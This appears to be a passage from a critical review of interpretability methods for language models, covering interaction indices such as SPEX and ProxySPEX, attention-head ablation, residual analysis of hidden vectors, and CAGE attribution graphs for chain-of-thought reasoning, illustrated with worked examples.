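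Half the prompts come from Wikipedia, which most language models train on. The interaction between "strong" and "spatial" that predicts "variation" could simply reflect how often "strong spatial variation" appears in scientific writing. A program that only counts which words occur together would probably find the same pair, but few people would say that it reasons.

Lou and colleagues point out that models from different families also have high similarity, so a shared architecture is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But different families can learn from much of the same text, and they aren't entirely separate. One of the advanced models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B, is a Llama model that DeepSeek trained further. BERT and RoBERTa learned to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, so predicting the next word is an unusual task for them. This may explain their low similarity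 better than a lack of ability.

To help test whether common phrases explain the shared interactions, researchers could include a simple word-counting model, use prompts about invented facts that no model has seen, or train two models on separate collections of text. If the language models still shared many more interactions with each other than with the word-counting model, common phrases would be a less likely explanation.

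Direct criticism of the primitive-patterns argument from outside Zhang's group is hard to find, and the group raises some of the best objections in its own papers. The group mainly replies that important interactions recur across different inputs and models. Lou and colleagues are also more cautious than the phrase "primitive inference patterns" suggests. They call their results preliminary and the similarity measure heuristic, and say the cause of the similarity remains open.

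### Two computations with the same interactions

Two programs can give identical outputs on every masked prompt and still work differently. Finding the same few interactions in every model therefore wouldn't show that models reason with them.

Suppose one program stores "never fails" as a fixed expression. It subtracts 1 for "never" and 2 for "fails", and adds 5 if it finds both. A second program has a general rule for negation. It scores "fails" as −2, but reverses the sign if "never" is present. If there is nothing to negate, "never" scores −1. In both programs, "disappoints" alone also scores −2.

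| Words present | Stored expression | Negation rule |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| "never" | −1 | −1 |
| "fails" | −2 | −2 |
| "never fails" | +2 | +2 |
| "never disappoints" | −3 | +2 |

Masking "never fails" provides only the information in the first four rows. Both programs have coefficients of −1, −2 and +5, so every interaction index gives them the same scores. Only the second program can handle "never disappoints", because the first has no stored entry for it.

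People who ask how a model reasons usually want to know whether it has memorised a phrase or learned a rule that works for new ones. Finding a coefficient of +5 for "never fails" in many reviews, or in many models, wouldn't settle the question, because a program that memorised the phrase and one that applies a rule would both produce it every time. Researchers can separate the two explanations by testing new phrases or changing something inside the network.

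### A reasoning error in GPT-4o mini

Kang and colleagues used SPEX to study a reasoning error in GPT-4o mini. In the classic trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading towards five people, and pulling a lever would divert it onto a track where it would kill one person. In their version, the trolley is heading away from the five people, and pulling the lever might only cause some physical strain. They asked the model whether "You should not pull the lever" is true or false. The sensible answer is "true", but GPT-4o mini answered "false" 92.1% of the time.

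Kang and colleagues masked words in the story with a marker for unknown text and left the question unchanged. The value function was the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False". According to the Shapley values, the two mentions of "trolley" contributed most to the wrong answer, while the last sentence, about physical strain, seemed to help the model. SPEX also found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and the two mentions of "trolley". "Pulling" appears only in the sentence that seemed to help, so the Shapley values give little indication that it is involved in the error.

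These four words are typical of the original puzzle, so Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may be overfitted to it. This hypothesis is reasonable, and finding it shows how SPEX is useful, because the story's 47 words form about 178,000 sets of four, too many for a researcher to check by hand.

But the interaction doesn't show that GPT-4o mini recalled the original puzzle. The model might instead have correctly inferred that pulling the lever was pointless but mishandled the "not" in the question, which would also produce the answer "false". The study can't rule this out because it never masked the question.

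Both explanations are easy to test. Asking whether you *should* pull the lever would show whether the "not" causes the error. Changing the trolley to a runaway cart and the lever to a button, with the rest of the story unchanged, would show whether the familiar words cause it. If the model answered correctly after that change, the case for overfitting would be much stronger. Kang and colleagues warn against overinterpreting results like these.

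### Interactions between attention heads

Butler and colleagues distinguish between finding which combinations of inputs matter and explaining how a model computes with them. They present ProxySPEX as a way to do the first before researchers attempt the second. They also apply it to parts of the network, treating the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the inputs.

The ProxySPEX experiment covered three groups of layers (1–3, 14–16 and 30–32), each with 96 attention heads. For each group, random sets of heads were switched off 5,000 times by setting their outputs to zero. The value function was the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history. ProxySPEX then chose which heads to keep, and the reduced model was tested on 111 other questions. It was more accurate than models reduced with LASSO or with the best of 5,000 random choices. Interactions, especially between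 heads in the same layer, accounted for a larger share of the effects in the later layers.

The test on new questions is good evidence that the interactions help predict which heads the model can do without. But it doesn't show that heads in the same layer exchange information. In a standard transformer they can't, because they all read the same input and the layer adds their outputs together. Any interaction between them must come from later computation or from the way researchers measure it.

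Measuring accuracy can create an interaction between heads whose effects on the correct option's lead are additive. For example, if the correct option needs a lead of 1.5 to win and two heads each add 1, the model answers correctly only when both heads contribute.

When Butler and colleagues removed some of a layer's heads, they scaled up the others to compensate, which can also create a nonzero interaction score between heads that work independently. In a layer with two heads that contribute a and b, keeping both gives a + b, but keeping one gives 2a or 2b. The pairwise formula then gives a + b − 2a − 2b = −(a + b). The effect is smaller with 32 heads, and it occurs in both early and late layers, so it doesn't by itself explain the increase in later layers. Repeating the experiment without rescaling would show how much it contributes.

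### Looking for interactions in hidden representations

Researchers can also study how a model combines words by examining the vectors it computes for them. *On the Geometric Structure of Token–Token Interactions in Deep Language Models* (ICML 2026) keeps one target token and the sentence structure fixed, changes other words, and measures how the target's vector changes. It covers Pythia, LLaMA and Mamba models with 160 million to 70 billion parameters.

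A layer can change a token's vector using only the information already in it, or by bringing in information from other tokens. The researchers therefore estimated the part of each change that depends on the token alone and subtracted it. The remainder, called the residual, separated different categories of context words more cleanly than the full change did. Where the researchers could isolate the interaction cleanly, adding the residual for one category back into the model shifted its outputs towards that category, and adding more shifted them further. Without the subtraction, the same kind of intervention was less precise and sometimes had the opposite effect.

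Yoo (2026), in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, describes a closely related method. For each token, Yoo finds the most similar vectors in the same layer and fits a simple function that predicts their values in the next layer. Applying this function to the token gives the part of the change that depends on the token alone, and the prediction error is the residual. To test whether the residual matters, Yoo replaced the real vector with the predicted one and measured how much the model's output changed. Larger errors went with larger changes, with average rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.91 for four Pythia models and 0.32 for DistilGPT2. A correlation is unsurprising, since a replacement further from the original vector would normally change the output more.

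Yoo doesn't equate the residual with an interaction between tokens, and the results support this caution. Where simple linear functions fitted worst, replacing the real vector changed the output by a KL divergence of 0.0075. A small neural network that also processed one token at a time reduced this to 0.0025, so about two thirds of the change came from the limits of the linear functions. The subtraction can also remove real interactions, because earlier layers have already added information from other tokens to each token's vector.

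The ICML study's interventions come closer than masking to showing how a model combines words, because they change the combined representation directly and measure the result. But the findings are about categories of words in controlled sentences. To explain why "never" and "fails" interact in one review, researchers would still need to find where the model combines them and change the representation there.

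### When a response includes written reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, holding that reasoning fixed can hide the prompt's influence. Suppose a prompt says that Ann has 3 apples, buys 2 more and then doubles her total. The model writes "3 + 2 = 5, and 5 × 2 = 10" and answers "10". With this reasoning in place, masking the "3" in the prompt barely changes the answer, although the model couldn't have solved the problem without that number.

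Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, try to recover this indirect influence. Their method, called CAGE, works with most attribution methods:

1. For each token of the response, score all the earlier tokens, both in the prompt and in the response.
2. Set negative scores to zero and scale the rest so that they add up to 1. These are the weights of the graph, with arrows that run from earlier tokens to later ones.
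3. Multiply the weights along each path from a prompt token to the part of the response under study, and add up the results for all paths.

The total influence of prompt token p on response token t is therefore

total(p → t) = w(p → t) + Σ w(s → t) × total(p → s)

where w is a weight from step 2 and the sum runs over all response tokens s before t. If A is the matrix of weights and I is the identity matrix, the formula A(I − A)⁻¹ gives all the totals at once.

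Walker and Ewetz score whole sentences to reduce computation. Suppose a written step gets 0.8 of its weight from sentence 1 of the prompt and 0.2 from sentence 2. The answer gets 0.1 of its weight directly from sentence 1, 0.3 directly from sentence 2 and 0.6 from the written step. Sentence 2 has three times as much direct influence on the answer as sentence 1. But adding the influence through the written step gives sentence 1 a total of 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58 and sentence 2 a total of 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42, so sentence 1 matters more overall.

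Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using five attribution methods. They compared it with the usual approach, which adds up only the prompt's direct influence. CAGE did better in all 120 deletion comparisons, by an average of 11% to 16% depending on the data and models. If the tests scored the whole generated text, as the description suggests, the usual approach was at a disadvantage because it ignores sentences that influenced only the reasoning. The comparison also leaves out ContextCite and similar methods.

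The second test used maths problems with irrelevant sentences added. It counts a necessary sentence as found if its share of the attribution is between 0.5 and 1.5 times what it would be if the necessary sentences split all the attribution equally. CAGE improved this score in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average, and its highest score was 0.635 out of 1. But the test doesn't check whether a method can tell necessary sentences from irrelevant ones. In the paper's example, the two kinds alternate, so a method that gave every sentence the same attribution would find all the necessary ones and score 1.

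One of the paper's examples also supports less than Walker and Ewetz infer from it. A prompt lists several facts and asks the model to repeat some of them. When CAGE explains the later facts in the response, it gives some weight to a fact already listed. Walker and Ewetz interpret this as the model tracking what it has listed to avoid repetition. However, they built the response by sampling facts from the prompt, so the model didn't choose which facts to list. Avoiding repetition would also make a fact less likely, and CAGE removes negative effects. A simpler explanation is that the response contains a copy of the earlier fact, so any weight on the copy passes back to the original in the prompt.

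Walker and Ewetz describe the graph as a simplified way to trace influence, not as a direct reading of the model's calculations. The graph also doesn't measure interactions. In the apple problem, the model needs both "3" and "2" to write "5". CAGE might give each number a weight of 0.5, but it would give the same weights if each number independently contributed half the effect.

To measure the interaction, a researcher could mask "3", "2", both or neither, and have the model write new reasoning each time. Suppose the model answers "10" with probability 0.9 when both numbers are present and 0.1 otherwise. The interaction is then 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.8. If the original reasoning stays in place, the probability might be 0.99 in all four cases, which makes the interaction 0. Both results are correct, but only the one with new reasoning shows that the model needed the two numbers together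 to solve the problem. Generating new reasoning takes more computation, because the researcher has to sample many responses to each masked prompt to estimate the probabilities.
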